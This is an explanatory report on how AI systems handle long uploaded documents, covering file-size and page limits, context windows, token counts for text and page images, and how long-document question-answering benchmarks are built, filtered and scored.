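# Question answering over long documents: file-size limits, context windows and what benchmarks show

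## From an uploaded file to an answer: megabytes, pages and tokens

Long-document question answering means answering questions about a text that runs to tens or hundreds of pages, such as an annual report, a contract or a machine manual. People now often upload the file, usually a PDF, to an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and type a question. These systems use a large language model, a program that takes in text (and, in most recent models, images) and generates text in reply. Companies also build this function into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

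A *file limit* caps the megabytes, pages or images in an upload. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request, as stated by its maker. A *token* is the unit of text a model processes, often a word or part of a word. Several current models have windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A model may accept a document without being able to answer questions about it, so researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of documents and questions with known answers. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what software does to a file before the model gets any of it.

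### One PDF, step by step

The average legal document in *DOCBENCH* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions about uploaded PDFs, has 58 pages and takes up 969 kilobytes (KB).

The provider's software first checks the upload against the file limits. According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, the megabyte and page limits apply to the whole request, so other attachments count toward them. The law report is within the limits at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

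The software then converts the file, because a language model cannot take in a PDF directly. A PDF stores characters with their positions on the page, along with any pictures. Text extraction copies out the characters, and page rendering draws each page as an image. A scanned page may contain only a picture of its text, in which case the software needs optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the characters.

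A component called the tokenizer splits the extracted text into tokens. By OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so the law report's 32,339 tokens are about 24,000 words. The count also depends on the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, its new tokenizer turned the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the old one, depending on the content. A document of 150,000 tokens under the old tokenizer could therefore come to about 200,000 under the new one.

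Page images become tokens too. Google's *Document understanding* puts each page at 258 tokens, after software has scaled large pages down and small ones up. At that rate the law report takes about 15,000 tokens as images. Anthropic's software sends Claude an image of every page together with the page's text, which uses far more tokens. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,050 tokens per page for PDFs of 50 to 100 pages sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5. (VLM stands for vision-language model, one that processes images as well as text.) The law report would take about 119,000 tokens at that rate. The same file can therefore count as 15,000, 32,000 or 119,000 tokens, depending on how it is sent to the model.

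The document's tokens must then fit in the context window, which they share with other text. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of any tools all count toward the limit, as does the answer, including any reasoning the model generates first. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of an application with a small window of 8,192 tokens. If it reserves 1,500 for the answer, it can send at most 6,692.

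An *over-length document* is one that exceeds a system's file limit or context window. Claude's API returns an error for such a document, as does OpenAI's by default. Another approach is *truncation*, which means cutting off whatever does not fit. RubyDoc.info's *Module*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library, lists a setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Under that setting, a report uploaded at the start of a long conversation is among the first items dropped.

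The model then generates its answer one token at a time. If the input nearly fills the context window, newer Claude models still accept the request and stop generating when they reach the limit, so the answer can be cut off even though the whole document fit.

### Three routes from the file to the model

Ak and colleagues treat the form in which a document reaches the model as a design choice that developers can vary independently. Most systems take documents through these steps by one of three routes or a mixture of them.

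In *parse-then-read*, software extracts the file's text and gives it to the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) on their own machines has to do some version of this, because the software that serves such models accepts text and at most images, never PDFs (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*). Most of the information lost is lost during extraction. Zou and colleagues used a standard PDF library for their open models and replaced every picture with a numbered placeholder, so a model asked about the height of a bar in a chart could not see the chart. Better parsing recovers some of this information. Mehta and colleagues had a second model transcribe tables, charts and figures into text and turn maps and floor plans into structured records, though they acknowledge that converting images to text loses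 some details a question may depend on. The extracted text may also be too long for the context window. Mehta and colleagues left 20 of 1,465 tasks out of their training run for this reason, all with documents of more than 300 pages.

Some parsers pass images along with the text but may limit how many. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, offers an OCR option that keeps all the extracted text but drops every image after the eighth.

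*Native PDF input* means sending the PDF itself to the provider, whose software turns it into text and images. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same pairing of extracted text and page images that Anthropic uses. Charts are kept only if the file is a PDF. OpenAI's software extracts only the text from Word files and slide decks, and OpenAI advises converting them to PDF first. Google's software also reduces other formats to plain text.

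Native input can still lose detail when pages are rendered as images, and the user may never know. Ak and colleagues found that the tokens charged per page fell from about 2,050 on documents of 50 to 100 pages to about 1,540 on documents of 100 to 150 pages, which they interpret as the API shrinking page images to fit a fixed budget. Part of that drop could reflect sparser pages in longer documents. Sparser pages cannot explain the fifteen-fold drop they found when they sent page images without text, from about 914 tokens per page to about 60, as documents passed the limit of 100 images per request and their pipeline packed several pages into each image. Other long PDFs could not be processed at all, and 736 of 2,325 questions failed when the researchers sent the whole file.

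Rendering PDF pages as images can also trigger a limit on the number of images. Alabdullah (2025) sent a PDF of about 20 pages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and got an error for sending 20 images when the maximum was 10, although the user had attached no images. Microsoft's support staff replied that a 160-page PDF of pure text had gone through, but that PDFs made up only of images failed with this error.

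*Retrieval* means giving the model only a few relevant pages or passages. Software splits the document, ranks the pieces by how well they match the question, and sends the top few. In tests by Ak and colleagues on one benchmark, five retrieved pages came to about 7,600 tokens per question, compared with 80,000 for the native PDF. If the search misses a relevant page, the model never receives it, however large its context window.

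Ak and colleagues measured how often a search placed at least one page with evidence among its top five results. A classic search by word overlap did so for 65.6% of questions on one of their two benchmarks and 74.0% on the other. The best search over page images reached 88.9% and 93.8%. These figures somewhat overstate how well retrieval works, since one page is enough to count as a hit and some questions need several. Some requests, such as a summary of the whole document, have no best page to find. In some newer systems the model itself requests pages, tables or further searches, one step at a time. It can then find a page that the first search missed, but it still won't see a page it never requests.

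### Why megabytes mislead

A file's size in megabytes is the number an uploader can see most easily, but it gives very little idea of how many tokens the document contains. The figures Zou and colleagues published for their 229 PDFs show this. The last two columns below come from dividing their averages for each type of document.

| Document type | Pages | KB | Text tokens | Tokens per page | KB per 1,000 tokens |
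|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 11 | 847 | 11,123 | 1,011 | 76 |
| Company annual reports | 192 | 6,594 | 149,409 | 778 | 44 |
| Government reports | 69 | 2,183 | 36,105 | 523 | 60 |
| Law reports | 58 | 969 | 32,339 | 558 | 30 |
| Newspaper front pages | 1 | 3,095 | 2,909 | 2,909 | 1,064 |

A scanned front page of the *New York Times* takes up three times as many kilobytes as a law report but holds less than a tenth of its text, so it uses about 35 times as many kilobytes per 1,000 tokens. The scan stores a photograph of the page, which takes far more space than text. At four characters per token, 1,000 tokens of plain English need only about 4 KB. The law reports use about seven times that because their files also contain fonts, layout and pictures.

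Suppose a system's only file limit is 50 megabytes. It would accept sixteen of these front pages, about 47,000 tokens in total, and reject a seventeenth even though the model had ample room for it. It would also accept 51 of the law reports, about 1.65 million tokens, which is more than a million-token window can hold. These figures are based on ratios of averages over 40 to 50 documents of each type, so a single file may differ greatly from its row. They also count only extracted text; a system that sends page images will use tokens for the images as well.

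Page counts predict token counts better than megabytes do, but tokens per page still vary about sixfold in the table. Providers' published figures for tokens per page can also be far off. In *Gemini API*, on Google's developer forum, Fredrik1 reported sending about 1,400 PDF pages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At Google's 258 tokens per page, they should have come to 361,200 tokens, about a third of the window. The API rejected them for exceeding 1,048,576 tokens, so the pages averaged roughly 750 tokens or more. A respondent explained that 258 was an approximate average for text-only pages. It is safer to get a count from the provider's own software. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* describes a service that returns one before the developer sends the request.

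### Accepting, receiving and using a document

"It can handle a 500-page PDF" may mean that the system accepts the file, that the model receives all of it, or that the model uses all of it. These claims are independent enough to need separate tests.

A successful upload doesn't show how much of the file the model will read. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as of June 2026 the product put only the first 110,000 tokens of a single long text document into the context window and sent the rest to a search index. ChatGPT Enterprise would accept the average annual report in the table, which has 149,409 tokens of text, but passages in the last 39,000 or so tokens would reach the model only if a search retrieved them. Those tokens are about a quarter of the report and often include the notes to the accounts. Some of the models ran only one search per prompt.

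One way to test whether the model receives the whole document is to compare the tokens the provider reports with the tokens the document should contain. Ak and colleagues found the shrinking page images this way. However, Google does not charge for text that its software extracts from a PDF for Gemini 3 models, so a bill may understate the input. Another test is to ask about a sentence on the last page. A right answer does not prove that the model received the whole document, because retrieval could have fetched only that sentence. A wrong answer could mean that the page never arrived or that the model failed to find the sentence in it.

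Separating those two explanations requires a controlled comparison. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same questions twice, once with only the pages that contained the evidence and once with the entire document. If a model does much worse with the entire document, the extra pages are hurting its performance. On the public benchmark they used, the drop was negligible. With page images, average accuracy was 65.9% on the evidence pages alone and 65.6% on the full documents.

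That result covers only documents of 50 pages or fewer, so it doesn't show how models perform when the context window is full. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which is why researchers distinguish the stated window from the *effective context length*, the longest input at which a model still meets a chosen score on a chosen task. Pottanigari and colleagues set the 50-page limit because they could send at most 50 page images per request. A longer document would have lost its last pages in the image condition but not in the text condition, and a lower score could then have meant either that the model missed the evidence or that it never received it.

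## What providers say their systems accept

File limits change often, so a figure needs a date. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *PDF support (beta)*, Claude's API accepted PDFs of up to 32 megabytes (MB) and 100 pages. Anthropic raised the page limit to 600 by 13 March 2026, for models with a million-token window, and raised the size limit to 128 MB between May and November. The average company annual report that Zou and colleagues collected has 192 pages, 6.6 MB and about 149,000 tokens of text. Its page count is almost twice the August 2025 limit and about a third of the 600-page limit.

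### Megabytes and pages

As of November 2026, Anthropic allows 128 MB per request to Claude's API, and OpenAI allows a combined 50 MB for all files in a request. As of June 2026, Google allows 50 MB per PDF. Developers who put a PDF inside a request to Claude first encode it as base64, which represents binary data as plain text and makes it a third larger. This increases the annual report from 6.6 MB to about 8.8 MB.

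The page caps differ more. Anthropic's is 600 pages, or 100 when the context window is smaller than a million tokens, and Google's is 1,000. OpenAI's current guide lists none. A contributor to *Open AI API file upload limitations on Chat Completions APi*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, recalled that the company had once documented a maximum of 100 pages per file. OpenAI may have dropped that cap or only stopped publishing it.

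All three companies also let developers store files on their servers before using them, under much higher limits: 500 MB per file according to Anthropic's *API overview*, 512 MB according to OpenAI's *Upload file* and 2 gigabytes according to Google's *File input methods*. Storing a file does not exempt it from the smaller limits on what goes to the model. Google applies its 50 MB cap to stored PDFs too, and one developer seems to have run into this cap. In *FileAPI PDF files upload issues*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they reported that every PDF above 50 MB failed with a message about "an invalid argument" that did not mention size. Anthropic recommends storage for large PDFs because a reference to a stored file keeps the request small, but it warns in *Vision*, its guide to image input, that requests with many large images can fail before they reach the 600-image cap.

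Claude's limits also depend on which company runs the servers. As of June 2026, Amazon's *API restrictions* gave a maximum of 100 PDF pages per request to Claude on its cloud service Bedrock and advised customers to split longer documents. Google's cloud limited requests to Claude to 30 MB in May 2026, when Anthropic allowed 32 MB.

| | Claude API | OpenAI API | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the file limits | November 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 |
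| MB sent to the model | 128 per request | 50 per request | 50 per PDF |
| PDF pages | 600 (100 with a smaller window) | none listed | 1,000 |
| MB per stored file | 500 | 512 | 2,000 |
| Context window, tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 (GPT-6 Astra) | 1,048,576 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

A document's kilobytes per page determine whether it reaches the megabyte cap or the page cap first. At Google, a file averaging more than 50 KB per page reaches the megabyte cap first. At Anthropic, the threshold is about 160 KB, after allowing for base64 encoding, which enlarges the file. The annual report has 34 KB per page, so a longer version would reach the page cap first at both companies. Newspaper front pages like the ones Zou and colleagues scanned, at about 3 MB each, would instead reach Claude's 128 MB cap after roughly 31 pages.

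### What happens past a limit

Most of the documented outcomes of exceeding a limit are refusals. A request to Claude that is too many megabytes gets error 413. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Cloudflare, which handles Anthropic's web traffic, sends this error before the request reaches the API servers. A request with too many tokens does reach them and gets error 400 with the message "prompt is too long". Anthropic publishes its page limit but doesn't describe what happens to a PDF that exceeds it. On the older models that Ak and colleagues tested, PDFs over the limit were at first processed with smaller page images, and longer ones failed.

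OpenAI does not say what happens to a request above 50 MB, but it points developers with large files to File Search, its retrieval tool. Google also does not say what happens to files above 50 MB or 1,000 pages. The forum thread about the invalid argument is the best evidence that Google refuses them.

Providers can lower the resolution even of documents well within the limits. Google shrinks any page larger than 3,072 by 3,072 pixels. Anthropic shrinks images that exceed a model's maximum resolution, though developers can ask for an error instead. In requests with more than 20 images, such as one that sends the report's 192 pages as separate images, Anthropic rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them. It advises keeping both sides within 3,000 pixels. OpenAI also shrinks images and, according to its image input guide, rejects any that still exceed 30,000 patches, the small squares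 into which software divides an image.

OpenAI raised its default resolution for PDF pages from low to high with GPT-5.6. A developer who relies on the default and switches from an older model to GPT-5.6 will send more detailed page images and pay for more tokens. The extracted text is the same at either resolution.

OpenAI says its software takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in an uploaded spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary. An answer about row 1,500 would have to rely on that summary. OpenAI recommends a tool that runs code on the spreadsheet for detailed analysis.

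According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app accepts 20 files per chat, up to 500 MB each, and PDFs of up to 1,000 pages. These limits are higher than the API's, but the app processes charts and pictures only in PDFs of 100 pages or fewer. For longer PDFs, Claude receives only the text. A PDF of more than 1,000 pages produces the message "Uploaded file is too large", whatever its size in megabytes.

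When a conversation in the Claude app nears the context window limit, software summarises the earlier messages if the user has a paid plan and has turned on code execution. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* adds that Projects, the app's shared workspaces, use retrieval. A first message that is too long on its own can still fail, in which case the user is advised to attach "fewer or smaller files" or start a new conversation, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*.

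ChatGPT limits the number of uploads as well as their size. According to OpenAI's *File uploads FAQ*, users can upload 80 files every three hours, or three a day on the free plan, and failed attempts can count toward the total. For long documents, the important change is the switch to retrieval, which ChatGPT Enterprise makes without refusing the file.

### Stated context windows

Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all have a context window of one million tokens. Older models have 200,000 unless Anthropic lists them as million-token models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google's document guide mentions "the model's context window" but gives no size. The error message that Fredrik1 received gives a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini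 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

Anthropic first offered the million-token window as a trial. In October 2025, its *Understanding the context window* listed the window for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* was out by 13 March 2026. From then on, requests of more than 200,000 tokens to these two models worked without a special setting and cost the same per token as short ones. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.5 at only 200,000 tokens. The smallest Claude models were the last to get the million-token window. AI Toolbox, a website about AI products, dates Haiku 5.5 to 7 October 2026, and its predecessor had a 200,000-token window.

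Chat products do not always offer a model's full context window. In the Claude app, Opus 4.8 has a window of 500,000 tokens, half of what it has through the API, while the newest models have the full million tokens in both.

A million tokens also holds less text than it used to. AI Toolbox estimates about 555,000 words on Claude models since Opus 4.7, compared with the usual estimate of 750,000, because of the new tokenizer. Page equivalents are even less precise. Anthropic's help page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text or more, which is 400 tokens per page or fewer. The annual report has 778 tokens per page, so 200,000 tokens would hold about 257 pages like it.

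None of these figures measures how well a model reads a document that fills its context window. Anthropic warns developers about accuracy on long inputs without giving numbers, but its March announcement includes one score, 78.3% for Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2. In this test, a model has to pick out one of several similar items in a very long conversation. Anthropic called this the best result among leading models at that length, but it chose which test to report, and a score on one synthetic task is weak evidence of how well the model reads contracts or annual reports.

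### One annual report against every limit

The report's 149,000 tokens of text fit in every window mentioned so far, including the 200,000-token ones. Even with the new tokenizer, the text takes up only about a fifth of a million-token window. Page images make the total hard to predict.

Ak and colleagues give a rate of about 7,000 tokens for a three-page PDF sent to Claude, which would put the whole report at 448,000 tokens. Anthropic's PDF guide of May 2026 gave the same figure for Claude on Amazon Bedrock with page images switched on, and 1,000 tokens for the three pages with text alone. Anthropic had removed both figures by November. The rate in the researchers' own logs was lower, at 2,050 tokens per page, which would put the report at about 394,000.

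Neither rate is safe for current models, because Anthropic has since raised the resolution at which Claude processes images. An image costs one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, rounded up on each side:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

Claude models before 4.7 shrink any image that would use more than 1,568 tokens. For Claude 4.7 and later, the limit is 4,784. Anthropic does not publish the resolution at which its software renders PDF pages, so the number of tokens per page is uncertain. At 144 dots per inch, the setting Ak and colleagues chose for their own page images, a US letter page would measure 1,224 by 1,584 pixels and use 44 × 57 = 2,508 tokens.

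| Tokens per page image | 192 page images | Images plus text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,568 (ceiling on older models) | 301,000 | 450,000 |
| 2,508 (letter page at 144 dots per inch) | 482,000 | 631,000 to 683,000 |
| 4,784 (ceiling on Claude 4.7 and later) | 919,000 | 1,068,000 to 1,120,000 |

The ranges in the last column allow for the new tokenizer. On Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which have the million-token window and the old image ceiling, 448,000 tokens is close to the most the report could need. On the newest models that figure is probably too low, and at the highest resolution the report would not fit in the window, even though it is 408 pages under the page cap. A developer can check the count first by sending the file to Anthropic's token-counting service.

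On Claude's API, a long PDF therefore fills the context window before it reaches the page limit. It would reach both limits at once at 1,667 tokens per page, and every estimate for this report is higher than that. At 7,000 tokens for three pages, a million-token window holds 428 pages. At 144 dots per inch, it holds roughly 290. Anthropic's May guide also warned that dense PDFs can fill the window before they reach the page limit.

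OpenAI's totals also depend on a guess about how many tokens a page image uses. The forum contributor who remembered the old page cap put it at no more than about 1,536, which gives 444,000 for the report. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* has an example in which GPT-5.6 reduces a very large image to 2,500 patches at high detail. If GPT-6 Astra treats pages the same way and counts one token per patch, the report comes to 629,000. Both totals fit within 922,000 tokens but exceed 272,000, the point above which OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price. The input for one question about the report would cost about $1.50 with text alone and between $9 and $13 with page images.

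At Google's 258 tokens per page, the images take about 50,000 tokens. If the extracted text counts toward the window even though Google does not charge for it, the total is about 199,000 tokens, or 19% of the 1,048,576-token window. The report's 192 pages are also 19% of the page cap, so a longer report of the same kind would reach both limits at about 1,000 pages. Fredrik1's 1,400 pages exceeded both. Developers can raise the image resolution on Gemini 3 models, and the window would then fill before the report reached the page cap.

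| Where the report goes | MB used | Pages used | Tokens used | First limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, million-token window | 7% | 32% | 45% to 112% | Tokens |
| Claude API, 200,000-token window | 7% | 192% | 197% to 224% | Over both |
| OpenAI API, GPT-6 Astra | 13% | No cap listed | 48% to 68% | Tokens |
| Gemini API | 13% | 19% | 19% | Pages and tokens together |
| Claude app | 1% | 19% | 15% to 20%, text only | 100 pages, for charts and pictures |
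| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not compared | Not compared | 136% of the 110,000 it loads | Tokens |

Both chat products accept the report, but neither gives the model all of it. The Claude app gives the model all the text but no charts, because the report is 92 pages over the limit for visual processing. Anthropic advises dividing large files, and splitting the report into two 96-page halves would bring each under the limit. ChatGPT Enterprise makes the last quarter of the report available to the model only through search, which OpenAI describes as ideal for "answering straightforward questions", such as what a company's policy on early retirement is. Search is less suited to questions that depend on combining several notes to the accounts.

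## Benchmarks built from real long documents

Even if an annual report fits within a provider's limits, a model may not be able to answer questions about it. To test this, researchers collect documents, write questions with known answers, try to prevent models from answering without reading the documents, and grade the replies. Their choices at each step affect the scores.

### Choosing the documents

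For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) recruited 97 people who held or were studying for a degree and had them upload files they had read or used themselves, such as research papers, textbooks and novels. Software converted each file to plain text and rejected any under 8,192 words. The benchmark has 503 questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. Only 300 of the questions concern ordinary documents, and the other 203 concern material such as computer code, long chat histories and tables.

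People often have questions about several files at once. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Loong, a benchmark built from 574 financial reports, 629 court cases and 764 academic papers in English and Chinese. Each input has 11 documents on average and runs from 10,000 to 250,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, released a smaller benchmark of the same kind, AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning). It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, which average 99,325 tokens per set. Individual documents run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *AA-LCR v1.1*, the page for the current version.

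*KG-QAGen* (2025) covers only credit agreements, which are contracts between a company and its lenders. Its 170 agreements come from the US securities regulator's public files and average about 84,000 tokens. *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes Medical Long Context Reasoning (MLCR), a benchmark from Wisedocs, a company in the medical claims business. Wisedocs wrote ten fictional patient cases for it, perhaps because real medical records are hard to publish. Each case is 25,000 to 64,000 tokens long and contains 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits.

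PDFs make a benchmark harder to build because whoever writes the answer key must know exactly what each PDF contains, and extraction software makes mistakes. For about half of *pdfQA*, Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing PDFs that also exist in a cleaner format, such as annual reports with a web version. They produced questions from the clean file and gave the tested models text extracted from the PDF. For the other half, they gathered nine existing sets of human-written questions and found the PDFs. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 273 PDFs full of charts, tables and pictures, with 51 pages on average.

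The last column of the table mentions LLM judges. An *LLM judge* is a language model that marks another model's answers.

| Benchmark | Source | Questions | Length of input | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Bai and colleagues | 503 | Median 54,000 words | Four-way multiple choice |
| Loong | Wang and colleagues | 1,600 | Average 110,000 tokens | LLM judge, 0 to 100 |
| AA-LCR | Artificial Analysis | 100 | Average 99,000 tokens | LLM compares the answer with a reference |
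| KG-QAGen | *KG-QAGen* | 20,139 | Average 84,000 tokens | Word overlap and LLM judge |
| pdfQA | Schimanski and colleagues | 4,023 | Research papers to annual reports | LLM judge, 1 to 5 |
| DocScope | Feng and colleagues | 1,124 | Average 25,000 tokens of text | LLM judges for evidence and answer |
| MLCR-AA | Wisedocs | 60, all private | 25,000 to 64,000 tokens | Three LLM judges |

### Writing the questions

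Wisedocs' medical cases include every main type of question. The simplest can be answered from one place in the document, such as a question about the date of an injury. Others need a few passages, for instance to match an operation with its outcome. Aggregation questions need the whole document. To find the longest gap in a patient's treatment, for example, a model has to work out the interval between every two consecutive visits. Unanswerable questions ask for something the document does not contain, and the model should say so. Wisedocs puts each unanswerable question in the same prompt as an answerable one, and the model has to answer one and decline the other.

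Wang and colleagues wanted Loong's questions to require every document in the input. In 641 of the 1,600 questions, the model has to sort items into groups, such as financial reports that meet different criteria, and any report it skips will be missing from its group. Another 300 questions ask for a comparison across documents, and 409 require a chain of reasoning, such as putting papers in the order in which they cite one another. In the remaining 250, however, a single document holds the evidence and the others are *distractors*, texts that resemble the evidence but do not answer the question.

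Writing LongBench v2's 503 questions took more than two months and cost 100,000 yuan. Bai and colleagues told the writers to avoid trick questions, simple lookups and anything that involved counting large numbers. The rule against counting excludes some aggregation questions that users of long documents ask.

Templates make writing questions much faster. For KG-QAGen, annotators marked the people, organisations, roles and addresses in each credit agreement and the links between them. Software stored the links as a graph and used it to fill in question templates, which produced 20,139 questions with known answers. The researchers made questions harder by increasing the number of links the model must follow, asking for several answers instead of one, and adding comparisons such as "which positions does A hold that B does not?" Replies of "Not found" rose from 15% on the easiest level to 77%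 on the hardest. The models had to answer 50 questions per prompt, so they might do better if asked one at a time.

Schimanski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, write half of pdfQA. For each question, their software picked 5 to 15 paragraphs that were close together or on a similar topic and gave GPT-4.1 randomly chosen instructions on what to write. Every question carries labels for ten properties, which the researchers call complexity dimensions:

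- the type of answer, its length, whether it takes reasoning, and the question's difficulty;
- the number of relevant paragraphs, how far apart they are, where in the file they are, and whether they are text or tables;
- the type of file and its length.

The researchers measured seven of these from the files. The other three (answer type, reasoning and difficulty) come from the instructions given to GPT-4.1. The difficulty labels seem meaningful, because all five tested models scored highest on "simple" questions and four of them scored lowest on "complex" ones. But no question draws on more than 15 paragraphs, so pdfQA includes nothing like the search for the longest treatment gap.

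A language model wrote DocScope's questions, and people supplied the answers. The benchmark includes 78 unanswerable questions. Researchers should report scores on these separately, because a model that says "not in the document" whenever it is unsure will do well on them and badly on the rest. GPT-5.4 was right on 64.0% of the answerable questions and 44.9% of the unanswerable ones, while Gemma-4-26B, a much smaller open-weight model, was right on 30.9% and 83.7%. Judging from the percentages, the test portion had only about 49 unanswerable questions, so each one changes a model's score on them by about two percentage points.

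### Blocking shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer correctly without reading the document, because it may have seen the document in training or know enough about the subject. The simplest check is to ask the question without the document. When Bai and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 33.1%, and four other models scored between 26% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less on questions about a single document, from 48.6% to 40.0%, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of those documents in training. Feng and colleagues ran a similar check with six models before finalising DocScope and discarded the questions that the models could answer without the document.

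Guessing can also score above the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. In LongBench v2, the correct option is C for about 30% of questions and A for 19%, so a model that always picked C would score about 30%. GPT-4o's overall score without the documents was only three points higher.

Wang and colleagues took nearly all their documents from 2024 because models of that time were unlikely to have trained on them. Newer models have probably trained on text from 2024, so this protection is temporary. Keeping questions private protects a benchmark for longer, and Wisedocs does this with its hardest questions, though it published its cases and easier questions. The human-written half of pdfQA is more likely to be in training data, because its questions come from public datasets, one of which dates from 2019.

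Models can take a shortcut on questions about long documents by answering from a few passages. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B only the passages that a search ranked highest. Overall scores fell, although the passages helped somewhat on questions with evidence in one document. The shortcut worked better on LongBench v2, although Bai and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't solve its questions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages than with the full input of up to 128,000. GPT-4o, given 128,000 tokens of retrieved passages, came within 0.6 points of its score on the full input.

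Finally, a question may be faulty or too easy. Schimanski and colleagues filtered pdfQA for both. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, first made three validity checks:

1. The question has to make sense for the whole document and have one definite answer. "What is the value in this table?" fails.
2. The answer has to be correct according to the paragraphs the question came from.
3. The answer has to remain correct when the model also gets the five other paragraphs most similar to the question, in case one of them contradicts it.

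For the difficulty filter, GPT-4o-mini received the entire document and tried to answer each question. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and the researchers deleted any question whose answer received full marks.

| | Written by GPT-4.1 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 7,655 | 22,866 |
| Removed by validity checks | 1,565 (20%) | 13,291 (58%) |
| Removed as too easy | 4,108 (67% of the rest) | 7,534 (79% of the rest) |
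| Questions left | 1,982 | 2,041 |

The human-written questions did worse on validity mainly because many were about a single table or passage and made little sense for a whole report. The filter was also strict, rejecting a question about employee numbers "according to the Employees table", apparently because a report might have more than one such table. Of the 2,041 human-written questions that remained, 1,369 come from Tat-QA, a dataset on financial tables and text, and 13 come from FinanceBench. An average over this half therefore mostly reflects performance on Tat-QA.

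Filtering a benchmark for difficulty by deleting the questions a model gets right leaves a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. Schimanski and colleagues checked for this by hand and found 88% of 200 GPT-written questions and 91% of 100 human-written ones entirely correct. A flawless model would therefore lose marks on roughly one question in ten.

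Filtering also biases a benchmark against the models used to filter its questions. Bai and colleagues sent back any question that GPT-4o-mini and two other models all answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini then scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark, below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B at 30.0%. Artificial Analysis required the students who wrote AA-LCR to find questions that three models failed, but it chose older, weaker models to avoid biasing the questions against any leading one.

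### Marking the answers

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark because software only has to compare letters. Bai and colleagues chose it because they consider word-overlap scores unreliable and LLM judges costly and possibly biased. But people asking about a contract they've uploaded don't supply four possible answers, and the options give the model something to look for in the text.

Open answers can be marked by exact match, which works for a date or a number but fails as soon as the wording differs. Word-overlap scores are more lenient. The most common is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

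F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Bank of America, N.A.", the answer "Bank of America" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 is 0.86. "Bank of Montreal" is the wrong bank but still gets 0.57, because two of its three words match. KG-QAGen reports both F1 and an LLM judge's score. On the easy questions, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-8B had the same F1 of 0.39, but the judge gave Qwen 3.39 and Llama 2.70.

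An LLM judge can accept different wording, but researchers still have to decide how to treat a partly correct answer. Many write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. The *mean rubric score* is the average share of criteria met, which gives partial credit. The *strict pass rate* is the share of questions on which an answer meets every criterion. Wang and colleagues report a version of each for Loong, where GPT-4 marks every answer from 0 to 100. They give the average mark and the share of answers with full marks. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 55.4 but got full marks on only 27% of questions. When it had to sort items into groups, it averaged 44.1 and got full marks on 9%, which is the more relevant figure for someone who needs a complete list.

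In Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* (August 2026), an answer passes only if it is both accurate, meaning nothing in it is wrong, and complete, meaning nothing important is missing. Three LLM judges vote on each, checking claims against the medical record itself because the reference answer only summarizes it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.7% on accuracy but 33.9% on completeness.

Before the judges vote, software rejects any answer more than five times as long as the reference, and this rule probably lowers some models' pass rates more than their published scores suggest. One version of Claude Opus 5 scored 88.6% on accuracy and 86.1% on completeness. Even if no answer failed both standards, at most 11.4% + 13.9% = 25.3% of its answers would fail and at least 74.7% would pass. Yet no version of Opus 5 passed more than 59.4%. Wisedocs attributes the gap to answers that meet only one standard, but these can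 explain only part of it. The length rule is the most likely cause of the rest.

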